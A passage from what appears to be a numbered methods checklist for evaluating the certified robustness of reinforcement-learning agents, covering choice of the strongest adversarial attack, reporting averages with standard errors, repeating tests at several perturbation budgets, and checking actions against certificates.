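6. Choose the strongest attack for each agent, whether trained or one-step, and run it on several hundred new episodes. Report this second average with its standard error and a histogram, and state how many adversaries the search included.
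7. Repeat the test at smaller and larger budgets. If the return rises with the budget by more than sampling noise, search again at the larger one.
8. Log the size of every perturbation and compare the agent's actions with its certificates. If a certified action changes within the certified budget, look for an error in the code or the proof.
9. Test perturbations outside the certified set last, and keep their results in a separate table.
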